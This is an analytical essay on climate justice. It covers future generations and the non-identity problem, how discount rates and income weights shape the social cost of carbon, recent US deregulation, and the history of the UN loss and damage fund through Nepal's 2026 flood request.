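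Gardiner objects in *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017) that such schemes can amount to buying off an "intergenerational climate Mafia". Broome and Foley accept much of the moral point. They compare the deal to paying someone who harms you every day to stop, which leaves you both better off but does not remove the injustice. They also agree that the best outcome would require a sacrifice from the present generation, and defend their plan only because negotiators have refused to make one. Broome and Foley restated the plan in a 2022 paper of the same title, but governments have not set up the bank.

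### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on which sperm meets which egg, and so on when people conceive and with whom. A large change in energy policy alters people's jobs, journeys and homes, and therefore who meets whom. After a couple of centuries, none of the people alive would have existed under another policy. Someone born into a hot world in 2200 could not have had a better life in a cooler one, because they would never have been born in it. If their life is worth living, today's emissions do not seem to have made them worse off.

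As Kelleher describes it, Broome replies by separating duties of justice, which people owe to particular individuals, from duties of goodness, which are duties to make the world better. Emissions make future lives worse than future lives could have been, whoever lives them. The duty of goodness therefore explains why polluting is wrong, but it gives no individual a complaint.

Other philosophers argue that future people can still have a complaint. Lukas Meyer defends a threshold view of harm, on which an act harms people if it causes them to fall below a decent standard of life, even if they would otherwise not have existed. This view gives little basis for complaint to people who live above the threshold but much worse than their predecessors. James Woodward argued in the 1980s that an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off overall. In his example, an airline refuses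 to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saved his life, but he still has a complaint. Critics answer that the man existed before the airline wronged him, whereas a person born in 2200 owes their existence to the policy they complain about.

A child born in 2020 and a farmer in Niger already exist, so emissions from now on can make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Claims that emissions from 1900 harmed people alive today are harder to defend, since hardly any of those people would have been born if the industrial revolution had gone differently.

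Kelleher also raises the problem against Broome's own proposal. The people who will live if emissions continue would not pay to prevent them, because they would be paying for their own non-existence. The people who would live in a cooler world would want the cuts. Each policy has its own winners, so standard economics cannot rank the policies. Arrhenius, in a response to *A World Climate Bank*, adds that the number of people can change. A larger stock of resources could still mean bad lives if many more people had to share it, so the claim of "no sacrifice" depends on a moral judgement about population. Broome concedes in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024) that common notions of efficiency fail in these comparisons, and describes a replacement that has less practical significance.

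Kelleher still thinks the plan can be saved. If nobody suffers by never being born, a generation that cuts emissions and compensates itself makes no one worse off. But by the same reasoning, a generation that keeps polluting makes hardly anyone in the distant future worse off either. Kelleher therefore relies instead on Broome's duties of goodness. The non-identity problem is no reason to stop caring about the future, but it means that distant people's protection may depend on how much living people care about the world they leave, rather than on a claim that someone could bring on their behalf.

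### What the theory predicts

In the example, the pollution continues because the emitter wants 10 and the victim has 5. Leverage can close that gap. If the victim can impose a cost of 6 on the emitter, perhaps by withholding a mineral, polluting is worth only 4 and the victim can afford to pay the emitter to stop. An ally who loses 6 from the same pollution could add that to the victim's 5. An enforceable right works even if the victim has no money. Polluting stops being worthwhile once the chance that a court will order the emitter to pay the full 30 exceeds one in three.

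*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives a more formal account of allies. Some countries in its model suffer from pollution and others do not. Members of a coalition choose their emissions to maximise their joint payoff, which for each member means emitting

e = α − ℓβE

where α measures how much the country gains from emitting, ℓ is the number of vulnerable members, β is the damage parameter and E is total emissions. A country that suffers no damage emits α if it stays outside, and less if it joins. Total emissions fall as the coalition grows and as more of its members are vulnerable. But the invulnerable country gives something up by joining, so it needs a reason to do so. If the others have to pay it, poor victims are back where they started. Allies who suffer from the same pollution are likely to be more reliable.

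Rights may attract allies. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) calls climate liability an academic question unless current court cases succeed, but suggests that a coalition of rich and poor countries might support it. Under the paper's definition of liability, the richest and poorest countries would be owed money on balance, and middle-income countries with carbon-intensive economies would owe it. That result depends on counting only the future damage from current emissions. If liability also covered past emissions, rich countries would owe much more and would probably not join the coalition.

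Future generations can't acquire leverage, so the theory predicts that they will do well where their interests match those of living people and badly where protecting them is expensive. It predicts that a seat in the talks will bring poor nations sympathetic wording more often than money, unless they have strong allies or can block something that others want. Large and lasting payments to a group with no leverage, allies or enforceable rights would count against the theory.

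## How economic models weigh poor and future people

Vanuatu can't pay the United States to burn less coal, but an economist advising the US government can still include Vanuatu's losses when working out how much coal is worth burning. Cost-benefit analysis could therefore protect people who have neither voice nor leverage in a decision. How well it protects them depends on how much weight the analyst gives each person's losses, and the usual weights favour people who are rich or alive now.

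The best-known product of these calculations is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage that one more tonne of CO2 does for as long as it affects the climate. If the figure is $50, a regulation passes the cost-benefit test only if it prevents emissions for less than $50 a tonne. Economists project the damage for each year, which requires disputed damage estimates, then convert each year's damage into today's money and add it up.

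### The discount rate

The conversion into today's money uses a discount rate, which economists often take from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who wrote about saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Delta (δ) is pure time preference, the percentage by which each year of delay, in itself, makes well-being count for less. Eta (η) measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. So ηg reduces the value of future dollars on the grounds that future people will be richer and need them less.

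Cato Institute's *How Should We Value Future* contrasts the 1.4% rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government with the 5.5% of William Nordhaus, the American economist who built the climate-economy models DICE and RICE. This is what the two rates do to $1 trillion of damage a hundred years from now:

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $250 billion |
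| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $5 billion |

At Stern's discount rate, it is worth spending up to $250 billion now to prevent the damage, compared with $5 billion at Nordhaus's. Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* uses a rate of 6% for Nordhaus and gets $2.5 billion, about a hundredth of Stern's figure. According to the article, this difference is enough to explain why the two economists reached different conclusions about climate policy.

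Most of the argument has been about δ, but δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and the growth term accounts for the other 2.7. Someone who accepted Stern's δ and Nordhaus's growth term would value the damage at about $18 billion, much closer to Nordhaus's figure than to Stern's.

The growth term is reasonable if the people who suffer the damage are richer than people today. But g is an average, and as *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* points out, many people do not get richer when average income rises. If the trillion dollars of damage falls on farmers who are no better off than farmers now, the growth term should be zero for them, and even with Nordhaus's δ the damage is worth about $226 billion today. Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and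 carbon prices*, built a version of RICE that includes inequality within each region. They found that if the poor suffer most of the damage, the effect on the carbon price can be as large as that of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

### Should well-being count for less because it comes later?

With δ at 1.5%, a person's suffering in a hundred years counts for 23% as much as it would today, and in two hundred years for 5%. Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a "weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024). A person's date of birth seems no better a reason to give their suffering less weight than their place of birth. Stern kept δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that a catastrophe wipes out humanity before those future people are born.

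Defenders of a higher δ argue that interest rates and the returns investors demand show that people do discount the future, so economists who choose a lower rate are imposing their own ethics on the public. But Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, distinguishes between impatience within one's own life and giving less weight to someone else's. A man who would rather have $100 now than $150 in ten years is making a choice about his own money, and it doesn't follow that his grandson matters less than he does. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, adds that market interest rates leave out the preferences of future people, who cannot lend or borrow today.

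A stronger argument for market rates is that the money has other uses. Instead of spending $100 billion now to prevent the trillion dollars of damage, a government could invest it at 5.5% and have about $21 trillion after a century, enough to compensate the victims many times over. This is a good argument if somebody keeps the money invested for the whole century and then gives it to the people whose land has flooded. Governments have no such fund for Bangladesh in 2126, and the future victims cannot make them set one up.

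A δ near zero, which gives later generations' well-being almost full weight, has awkward results too. If those generations will be much richer, it can require large sacrifices from poorer people today for their benefit. A high η prevents this by making an extra dollar for a rich descendant count for little. Ethical arguments for a low δ therefore do not settle the discount rate, which also depends on η.

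Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate but argued that economists are much less sure which rate is right than they usually admit. Allowing for that uncertainty moves the result closer to Stern's. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the expected present value of a trillion dollars a century from now is halfway between $250 billion and $5 billion, or about $127 billion. A single rate of 2.1% would give the same value, whereas the midpoint of the two rates, 3.45%, would give only $34 billion. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, find that disagreement between people about how to value the future also greatly raises the social cost of carbon.

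### Negishi weights

The idea that a dollar matters less to a rich person also applies within a generation. Economists often assume that a person's well-being is the logarithm of their consumption c (η = 1). An extra dollar is then worth 1/c, so a dollar lost by someone who consumes $1,000 a year does 50 times as much harm as one lost by someone who consumes $50,000.

A model that maximises total well-being on this assumption will recommend taking money from rich regions and giving it to poor ones until incomes are equal. The builders of RICE and similar models did not want that result. To prevent it, they multiply each region's well-being by a Negishi weight, named after the economist Takashi Negishi and set in proportion to the inverse of what an extra dollar is worth there:

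| | Consumes $1,000 a year | Consumes $50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from losing $1 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Negishi weight | 1 | 50 |
| Weighted harm | 0.001 | 0.001 |

As Stanton describes it, modellers first run the model with no weights and no trade or transfers between regions. They use the results to calculate weights for each period, then run the model again with those weights fixed. A dollar now counts the same everywhere, so moving money between regions no longer improves the model's result. But the well-being of the person on $50,000 also counts 50 times as much as that of the person on $1,000.

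The modellers Stanton quotes were open about their reasons, at least to other economists. Klaus Keller and co-authors wrote that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Alan Manne, who helped build the model MERGE, said the weights could be interpreted as each region's "dollar voting rights" over the world's resources. Under such a system, a person without money has almost no vote. If AI systems or their owners did most of the spending, the same rule would give them most of the votes.

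Stanton's main criticism is that these models are inconsistent. They assume that a dollar matters less to the rich when comparing the present with a richer future, which is a reason to spend less on cutting emissions now, but they drop this assumption when comparing rich and poor regions today. Both choices favor rich people alive now. Stanton also thinks that most people who use the results don't know that "optimal" means optimal provided nobody redistributes income. Stanton's suggested remedies include publishing results with and without the weights, or adding up money instead of well-being, which would at least treat income differences between generations and between regions the same way.

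The usual defence is that redistribution belongs to other policies. Rich countries are not going to equalise world incomes, so a plan that relies on their doing so is useless to a climate negotiator. If they did want to help the poor, cash would probably do more good per dollar than a high carbon price, and it would help people who are poor now rather than their possibly richer grandchildren. This is a fair argument against using climate policy as a substitute for aid, but it relies on the other policies existing. A similar idea holds that a policy is an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers. Stanton quotes Amartya Sen's objection that this test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, and that if they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should call the policy an improvement.

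The defence also conflates whether the model may move money between regions with how much it counts a flood in a poor one. A modeller can forbid transfers and still count the flood at its full effect on well-being. The economist Brad DeLong argues in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* that good policy should weigh each person's well-being equally even if redistribution will never happen.

Giving more weight to poor people doesn't automatically lead to a higher carbon price. They suffer more from climate damage, but if the carbon price is the same everywhere, they also suffer more from paying it. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares different weights in the climate-economy model RICE and finds that taking account of inequality lowers the optimal level of emissions, even without transfers.

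### Giving the poor more weight

Equity weights go the other way from Negishi weights. Analysts keep the harm in dollars but multiply it by more than one if the victim is poor. The version that the US government adopted in 2023, as an option for its agencies, was

w = (y / y_US)^−η

where y is the typical income of the group affected, y_US is the median American income and η is 1.4. A group with half the American median gets a weight of 2.6, and a country with a third of it gets nearly 5.

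Prest and colleagues applied the formula to one of the three models behind the official US social cost of carbon, which was then $190 a tonne. They based the weights on national incomes and changed nothing else. The weights raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The median American is richer than about 90% of the world's people, so almost everyone outside the US gets a weight above one. The weighted figure is more than $1,300 if δ is 0.1%, and $400 if δ is 1.5%.

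These figures are sensitive to η, since a value of 2 would multiply the social cost of carbon by more than 25. They also depend on measuring harm in dollars as an American values them. Germany uses German incomes, and a poor country that used its own would get a much lower number. Prest and colleagues explain that this choice of incomes doesn't change which policies pass the test, as long as analysts weight costs and benefits the same way. An agency that weighted climate damage but not the higher electricity bills of poor Americans would be applying the weights inconsistently.

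Probably no government would use these weights consistently. With η at 1.4, a dollar to someone on $1,000 a year counts about 240 times as much as a dollar to someone on $50,000. A finance ministry that applied this ratio would send much of its budget abroad. Equity weights show how much of the harm analysts miss when they add up unweighted dollars, but politicians who answer to domestic voters have little reason to act on them.

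Whether to count foreigners matters about as much. According to Prest and colleagues, including or excluding people outside the US can change the social cost of carbon by a factor of ten. Together, these choices could put the damage from the same tonne of emissions at around $20 or over $1,300.

### The value of a life in 1995

In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, was preparing a chapter on the social costs of climate change. According to India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995), the chapter drew on studies that valued a life in a poor country at a fifteenth of a European's or American's. On those values, 1,000 deaths in Bangladesh would count as the same damage as about 67 in Belgium.

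The ratio came from a standard method. Suppose 10,000 people each face a one in 10,000 risk of death, so that on average one will die. If each would pay $150 to remove the risk, economists put the value of preventing the death at $1.5 million. If they are poor and would pay only $10 each, the value is $100,000. Within one country this makes some sense, because a poor government that spent $1.5 million on every life saved by safer roads would have less left for food and clinics, which its people may want more. It makes much less sense when the people creating the risk are rich and live elsewhere. As in Coase's bargain, the villager's $10 mostly reflects how little money the villager has.

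Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small British campaign group, led the opposition and told The Independent that the figures seemed to "endorse the economics of genocide". According to Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet*, the method put total damage in rich countries at twice that in the rest of the world, although rich countries had only 20% of the world's people. Meyer also found that the estimates contradicted the IPCC's own emission forecasts, according to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995). The estimates assumed that people in poor countries would stay poor and so would pay little for safety, while the forecasts assumed that they would get richer.

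Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* describes how the dispute spread after Meyer alerted developing countries. At the first COP, in April 1995, India's delegation called the analysis "absurd and discriminatory". At an IPCC meeting in Geneva that July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said it contained errors. Richard Tol, a lead author, replied that the IPCC's job was to review the existing literature. David Pearce, a British economist and another author, told Times Higher Education that the critics did not understand the method. One of the chapter's authors also told New Scientist that the chapter contained plenty to justify action on climate change. In September, Meyer and a colleague published their own calculation, *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (1995), after Tol and the economist Samuel Fankhauser had commented on a draft.

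The objectors got part of what they wanted. According to Times Higher Education, the revised summary acknowledged that valuing every life equally would have reversed the chapter's conclusion. In 2001 the IPCC went further and recommended that studies value lives using one average world income, "in order to treat all human beings as equal", according to IPCC (2007). Equity weights can have much the same effect. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income and η is 1, someone with a fifteenth of another person's income gets fifteen times the weight, so their lives count equally. Under Negishi weights, the richer person's life still counts fifteen times as much.

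Having a voice helped poor countries here. The IPCC needs governments to accept its reports, so delegates from poor countries could delay a text that insulted their citizens. A campaigner in London checked the text closely for them, and China, India and Brazil were hard to ignore. But they won only a change in wording and method, which cost rich countries almost nothing. People who will be born in 2100 had no delegates in Geneva to object to the discount rate.

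### Official practice in 2026

Governments differ widely in how they value climate damage. As of 2024, Germany used equity weights in its official social cost of carbon and the UK allowed them in cost-benefit analysis, according to Prest and colleagues. The United States, whose agencies rely on cost-benefit analysis more than those of most governments, has gone from a high social cost of carbon to almost none.

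According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), American agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon since 2008. In December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) more than tripled the official figure to $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, mainly by lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2%. The lower rate alone raises today's value of a trillion dollars of damage in 100 years from $52 billion to $138 billion.

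On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order disbanding the group responsible for estimates of the social cost of carbon. Nine days later the Transportation Department stopped using them (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*). In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, sent to agencies in May, the White House official Jeffrey Clark (2025) wrote that he expected them to need a dollar value for emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He told them to consider only effects within the United States unless the law requires otherwise, and to base any calculation on guidelines from 2003, whose standard discount rates are 3% and 7%. At 7%, a trillion dollars of damage in a hundred years is valued at about $1 billion today.

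Clark's stated reason is that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public. They do range from $20 to $1,300. But when an agency states the cost of a regulation in dollars and leaves the climate benefit blank, the benefit counts as zero in the total, which is less plausible than most of the estimates. Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason for a higher figure. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the social cost of carbon for the US government, said the policy would be guided by "feelings, not facts", as the journalist Lisa Friedman reported. The restriction to domestic effects is easier to defend, since American voters elect the government and pay its bills. But if every country counted only domestic effects, each would ignore the harm it does to the others, and small countries would suffer most.

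Two large repeals followed in 2026. In February, citing its reading of the Clean Air Act, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and abolished emission standards for vehicles. The agency's accounts still included some climate damage, which Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* describes as part of all four scenarios that the agency analysed.

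The EPA repealed most carbon standards for power plants in September and estimated the savings at $160 billion, according to GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. Outside economists estimate in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that the costs of such a repeal could exceed its benefits by about $1.5 trillion, even before counting air pollution. The campaign group NRDC has sued, and Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) accuse the agency of hiding $2.2 trillion in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*. Some states still use the social cost of carbon. Pope (2026) reported in October, in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it.

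## The negotiations over loss and damage, 1991 to 2026

Small island states first asked industrialised countries to pay for climate damage in 1991. A UN fund now exists for this purpose, and developing countries hold most of the seats on its board. But in late November 2026 countries hit by disasters were still waiting for its support, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026). The islands have had a voice in these talks from the start but very little leverage, so the negotiations are a good test of how much a voice can achieve without it.

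### Vanuatu's insurance pool

While governments were still drafting the climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of AOSIS. The pool would compensate small islands and low-lying developing countries for damage from rising seas. Industrialised countries would have to pay into it, each according to this formula:

share = ½ × (its GNP / GNP of all industrialised countries) + ½ × (its CO2 / CO2 of all industrialised countries)

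Gross national product (GNP) is roughly a country's total income. A country with a third of the group's income and 45% of its emissions would have paid about 39% of the bill. AOSIS took the idea from a 1963 treaty on nuclear accidents, under which governments share the cost of compensation, half according to national income and half according to reactor capacity. The formula therefore based each country's share on its ability to pay and the risk it created.

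The proposal was modest in some ways. It covered only sea level rise, and the pool would pay nothing until the rise reached an amount and a rate that the parties would agree in advance, so few finance ministers in office in 1991 would have expected to face a large claim.

Industrialised countries still refused the insurance pool. The Convention mentions insurance only in a list of measures for the parties to consider, and Climate Funds Update notes that it does not explicitly mention loss and damage. *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year* (Mersie, 2025) reports that rich countries worried for years that a fund would signal liability for their past emissions and lead to unlimited payments. The worry about unlimited payments is reasonable, since damage estimates are in the trillions, but the parties could have capped the pool. The worry about liability was harder to address, because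 half of each country's share depended on its emissions and paying it would have come close to admitting a debt.

Several Pacific states, including Nauru and Tuvalu, declared when they joined the Convention that they were not giving up any rights under international law concerning responsibility for climate damage. The declarations brought in no money, but they preserved a claim that island states later took to the International Court of Justice.

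### A mechanism in Warsaw, an article in Paris

The words "loss and damage" first appeared in a COP decision in Bali in 2007. A year later AOSIS proposed a larger version of its earlier pool, which combined insurance, compensation for damage from slow changes such as sea level rise, and help with reducing risks. Developed countries agreed to study the subject, and in Doha in 2012 the parties promised to set up some kind of institution the following year.

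That conference opened in Warsaw three days after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines and killed more than 6,000 people. Developing countries asked for a body with its own money, separate from adaptation, since people can't adapt to the loss of their island. Developed countries wanted to keep the subject under adaptation, where they already had commitments and funds. G77 negotiators walked out of one session in the early hours. The parties eventually created the Warsaw International Mechanism, which had no money to hand out. Its job is to improve knowledge, coordinate the organisations involved and "enhance" action and support. Developed countries got it placed under adaptation, and the G77 got a sentence acknowledging that loss and damage sometimes involves more than adaptation can reduce.

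Later reviews of the mechanism included calls for more finance but provided none, according to Climate Funds Update. In 2019 the parties created the Santiago Network, which arranges technical help for vulnerable countries. In 2025 Vanuatu became the first country to receive this help, 34 years after it had proposed the insurance pool.

In Paris in 2015, AOSIS and the least developed countries asked for a separate article on loss and damage in the new treaty. Earlier drafts had also included a facility to coordinate help for people displaced by climate change. The United States would accept an article, but nothing a court could use as grounds for compensation. John Kerry, then secretary of state, said Congress would never agree to a legal remedy.

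The two sides made a trade. The vulnerable countries got Article 8, which recognises the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage and says that parties "should" strengthen action and support. They settled for a task force instead of the displacement facility. The US got paragraph 51 of the decision that adopted the treaty, which states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Developed countries also kept loss and damage out of Article 9, which obliges them to help pay for emission cuts and adaptation.

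Paragraph 51 limits what countries can claim under Article 8, but it doesn't limit claims under the rest of international law. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states can owe reparation for climate harm. The islands also had a decent reason to accept the paragraph, because a treaty with a stronger Article 8 but without the US, the largest historical emitter, might have been worth less to them. But the exchange favored the US, which gave up very little for protection from claims under Article 8, while the islands got recognition of a problem without anyone being required to pay for it.

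### Refused in Glasgow, agreed in Sharm el-Sheikh

The G77 and China, who represent most of the world's population, asked for a loss and damage finance facility at COP26 in Glasgow in 2021. The US and the EU refused, arguing that humanitarian aid, insurance schemes and existing climate funds already covered much of the need and that a new institution would take years to set up. The parties agreed instead to three more years of talks about funding, called the "Glasgow Dialogue". Scotland, which is not a party to the Convention, offered £2 million, partly to embarrass other governments.

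A year later, at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, developing countries got the fund they wanted. They first had to get funding for loss and damage onto the formal agenda, where it had never been before. Developed countries accepted the item on the understanding that the outcome would not involve liability or compensation, then resisted a new fund for most of the conference. Near the end, the EU offered one on condition that it served only the most vulnerable countries, that more countries paid into it (China above all), and that the parties also agreed to stronger emission cuts. The US dropped its objections two days later, and the parties agreed to create the Loss and Damage Fund.

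The G77 had stayed united, with China and the oil exporters alongside the islands, and could have refused to agree to anything else. This fits the theory that poor nations do better when they have strong allies or can block something that others want. It was also a bad year for rich nations to refuse, because Pakistan, which chaired the G77, had just had floods that affected 33 million people and displaced eight million, and the conference was in Africa.

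Bargaining power doesn't explain everything, though. The EU got a reference to "particularly vulnerable" countries but not the emission cuts it wanted, and the question of who would pay went to a committee. Denmark had promised money for loss and damage two months before the conference, when nobody could have forced it to. Concern for the victims, or embarrassment, probably contributed. Agreeing was also cheap, since the decision created a fund without requiring anyone to put money in it.

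### Who should run the Fund?

A committee of 24 members, 14 of them from developing countries, spent 2023 designing the Fund. Climate Funds Update describes disagreements about almost every part of it:

| Question | Developed countries | Developing countries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should it pay for? | A few gaps in existing aid, such as migration | Everything from rapid response to long-term rebuilding | A broad list, with a "focus on priority gaps" |
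| Who should be eligible? | A limited number of especially vulnerable countries | All developing countries | "Particularly vulnerable" developing countries, so far with all of them free to apply |
| How should it divide the money? | Separate sub-funds that donors could choose between | One pot with several themes | The board decides later |
| Where should it be? | At the World Bank | Independent of the Bank | At the Bank for four years, on conditions |
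| Who must pay? | Nobody | Developed countries | Nobody |

The World Bank's role was the most contentious issue. Developing countries feared that its involvement would weaken the Fund's accountability to the climate talks, where they have a seat and a veto. Votes at the Bank depend largely on how much capital a country has put in. Developed countries argued that the Bank would get the Fund working sooner and attract more money. Their argument had some merit, since a new institution would have had to set up its own systems, including payroll and accounting rules, before it could pay anyone.

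Developing countries dropped their opposition to the World Bank hosting the loss and damage fund, without getting a commitment from developed countries to pay into it. The parties adopted the fund's whole design on the first day of COP28 in Dubai. The decision urges developed countries to provide support and encourages other countries to do so, but both kinds of contribution are voluntary.

Donors have not given much more since Dubai, and the World Bank's role as trustee, holding the Fund's money, has slowed the Fund down in at least one way. Under their agreement, recipients' safeguards must be "functionally equivalent" to those of development banks, and the Bank must be satisfied with how the Fund's board judges this. *From Plans to Action* (Mwale, Gaulin and White, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the board approved payments directly into national budgets, which many developing countries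 had wanted. In July the board and the Bank were still arguing about what counts as equivalent.

Hong (2026), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role*, describes how this held up a $7.5 million scheme to help governments prepare their applications, with at most $250,000 for each country. South Africa's Richard Sherman proposed that the board's co-chairs sign the agreements, to avoid the question of equivalence. The EU's Jan Dusík wanted the Bank to sign, for consistency, and France's member said it was unclear what signing would mean for the co-chairs. These are ordinary concerns about who is answerable for public money, but the legal dispute delayed help for countries with few officials to spare. Hong, writing for Third World Network, attributes the Bank's objections to unnamed sources.

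### What donors promised and what they paid

Donors pledged $661 million in Dubai. The United Arab Emirates, which the Convention classes as a developing country, offered $100 million, about as much as Germany. The US offered $17.5 million, about one fifteen-thousandth of what Callahan and Mankin estimate American emissions cost India alone.

The US left the Fund in 2025, just after President Trump returned to office. Its pledge was about 2% of the total, so the immediate loss was small. The Fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Mersie that the important fact was that the other 27 contributors had stayed. His point holds for the existing pledges, but raising billions will be much harder without the world's largest economy.

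This is how far the money had got:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Countries had requested (June 2026) | $2.8 billion |
| Donors had pledged (May 2026) | $822 million |
| Donors had signed agreements to pay (May 2026) | $592 million |
| Donors had paid in (May 2026) | $456 million |
| The board had allocated to the start-up phase (July 2026) | $350 million |
| The board had set aside for Nepal (October 2026) | $21.6 million |
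| Countries had received (late October 2026) | Nothing |

Some of the gap between pledges and payments is due to timing rather than bad faith. Mwale and colleagues point out that several agreements spread payments over years, with some instalments due as late as 2028. Signed agreements cover $136 million of the $366 million still outstanding in May, and the other $230 million has no agreement.

Climate Funds Update cites an estimate that loss and damage in developing countries will reach $447–894 billion a year by 2030. At the lower figure, the full $822 million pledged would cover about 16 hours of damage. Such estimates depend on disputed damage models, but the pledges would be small even if this one were ten times too high. Donors never agreed that the Fund should pay for everything, and they describe it as one part of a "mosaic" of aid, insurance and development loans.

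The Green Climate Fund, which pays for emission cuts and adaptation in developing countries, approved its first projects in 2015, about five years after the parties agreed to create it. The Loss and Damage Fund will have taken about four years if it approves its first projects in December 2026. Its slowness therefore looks normal for a new climate fund, and the weakness of its claimants is not needed to explain it.

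Donors pledged more than $10 billion to the Green Climate Fund in its first round, about twelve times as much as they have pledged to the loss and damage fund. Part of the reason may be self-interest, since a solar plant in India also slows warming in Germany, but Germans don't benefit from a rebuilt school in Nepal. However, the Green Climate Fund also aims to spend half its money on adaptation, which mostly helps the recipients. Fear of liability and tighter aid budgets in the 2020s probably explain some of the difference too. Public pledges for all kinds of climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Resilience's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026).

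### 176 requests and a start-up budget of $250 million

The Fund's board has 26 members, 14 from developing countries and 12 from developed ones. In April 2025 it met in Barbados to plan a start-up phase. With a day to go the members still had not agreed, and the Barbadian member, Elizabeth Thompson, threatened to lock the others in the room until they did. They settled on $250 million in grants of $5–20 million each, with half the money going to small island states and least developed countries.

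Governments had submitted 176 requests worth $2.8 billion by the end of June 2026. The average request was $15.9 million, so the original budget could pay for about 16 of them, or one in eleven.

The board could have approved the first grants in July, as the secretariat had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, for a total of $77.4 million. The board did not consider them and asked instead for a "starter package" of projects that would test different approaches and ways of paying. It put off the decision until its next meeting, which it moved from October to 15–18 December to give the secretariat time to review more requests. It also added $100 million to the start-up phase, $92 million for projects and $8 million for fees.

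The official reason for waiting was to treat all applicants fairly, and it has some merit. If the board had approved whichever requests were ready first, governments with more staff would have had an advantage. The member from the Cook Islands complained about this kind of "first come first serve" competition. But others objected to the package. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda said that it would shut out projects the board had not yet seen, and that the board had to choose between projects only because the Fund had too little money. Belize's member said that countries should not have to compete for a place in the queue.

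According to Hong, again citing unnamed sources, developed countries had wanted to postpone approvals to the meeting after that, which The Kathmandu Post's *Climate loss and damage fund moves to consider urgent support for Nepal* (2026) dates to March 2027. Hong also reports that they rejected a pledging event in 2026 and wanted the text to use "encouraging" new contributions instead of "urging" them. Saudi Arabia, speaking for Asia-Pacific countries, insisted on "urging" and won. Its argument was stronger, since the Dubai decision already used the word for developed countries. The position was also easy for Saudi Arabia to take, because the Convention does not class it as a country that has to pay.

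Developing countries can use their majority on the board to have a meeting held earlier or change a verb in a text, and they have some say over who receives grants, but they can't make donors pay.

### Nepal's request

On 26 August 2026 a mass of rock and ice broke off a mountain near the Nepal-China border. The floods that followed killed more than 1,400 people, left over 5,000 missing, and damaged or destroyed 12 hydropower plants, some still under construction. Nepal's government put the physical damage and economic losses at $2.7 billion and the cost of recovery and rebuilding at about $4.7 billion.

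The request to the Fund went through these steps:

1. Five days after the flood, Nepal's finance and environment ministers wrote to the Fund, as Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, reports.
2. On 2 September, board members from Africa, Asia-Pacific and the least developed countries formally asked for an emergency meeting, according to Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test*.
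3. The co-chairs replied with sympathy and said they were working to respond as fast as possible, according to Himal Press' *FRLD responds to Nepal's request for immediate support following Bhotekoshi flood* (2026).
4. On 22 October, eight weeks after the flood, the board held the first emergency meeting in its history. It provisionally set aside $21.6 million, of which $1.6 million is for oversight costs, and let Nepal apply outside the normal application period.
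5. Nepal must now submit a detailed proposal, and the board must approve it before any money moves. There is no firm timetable.

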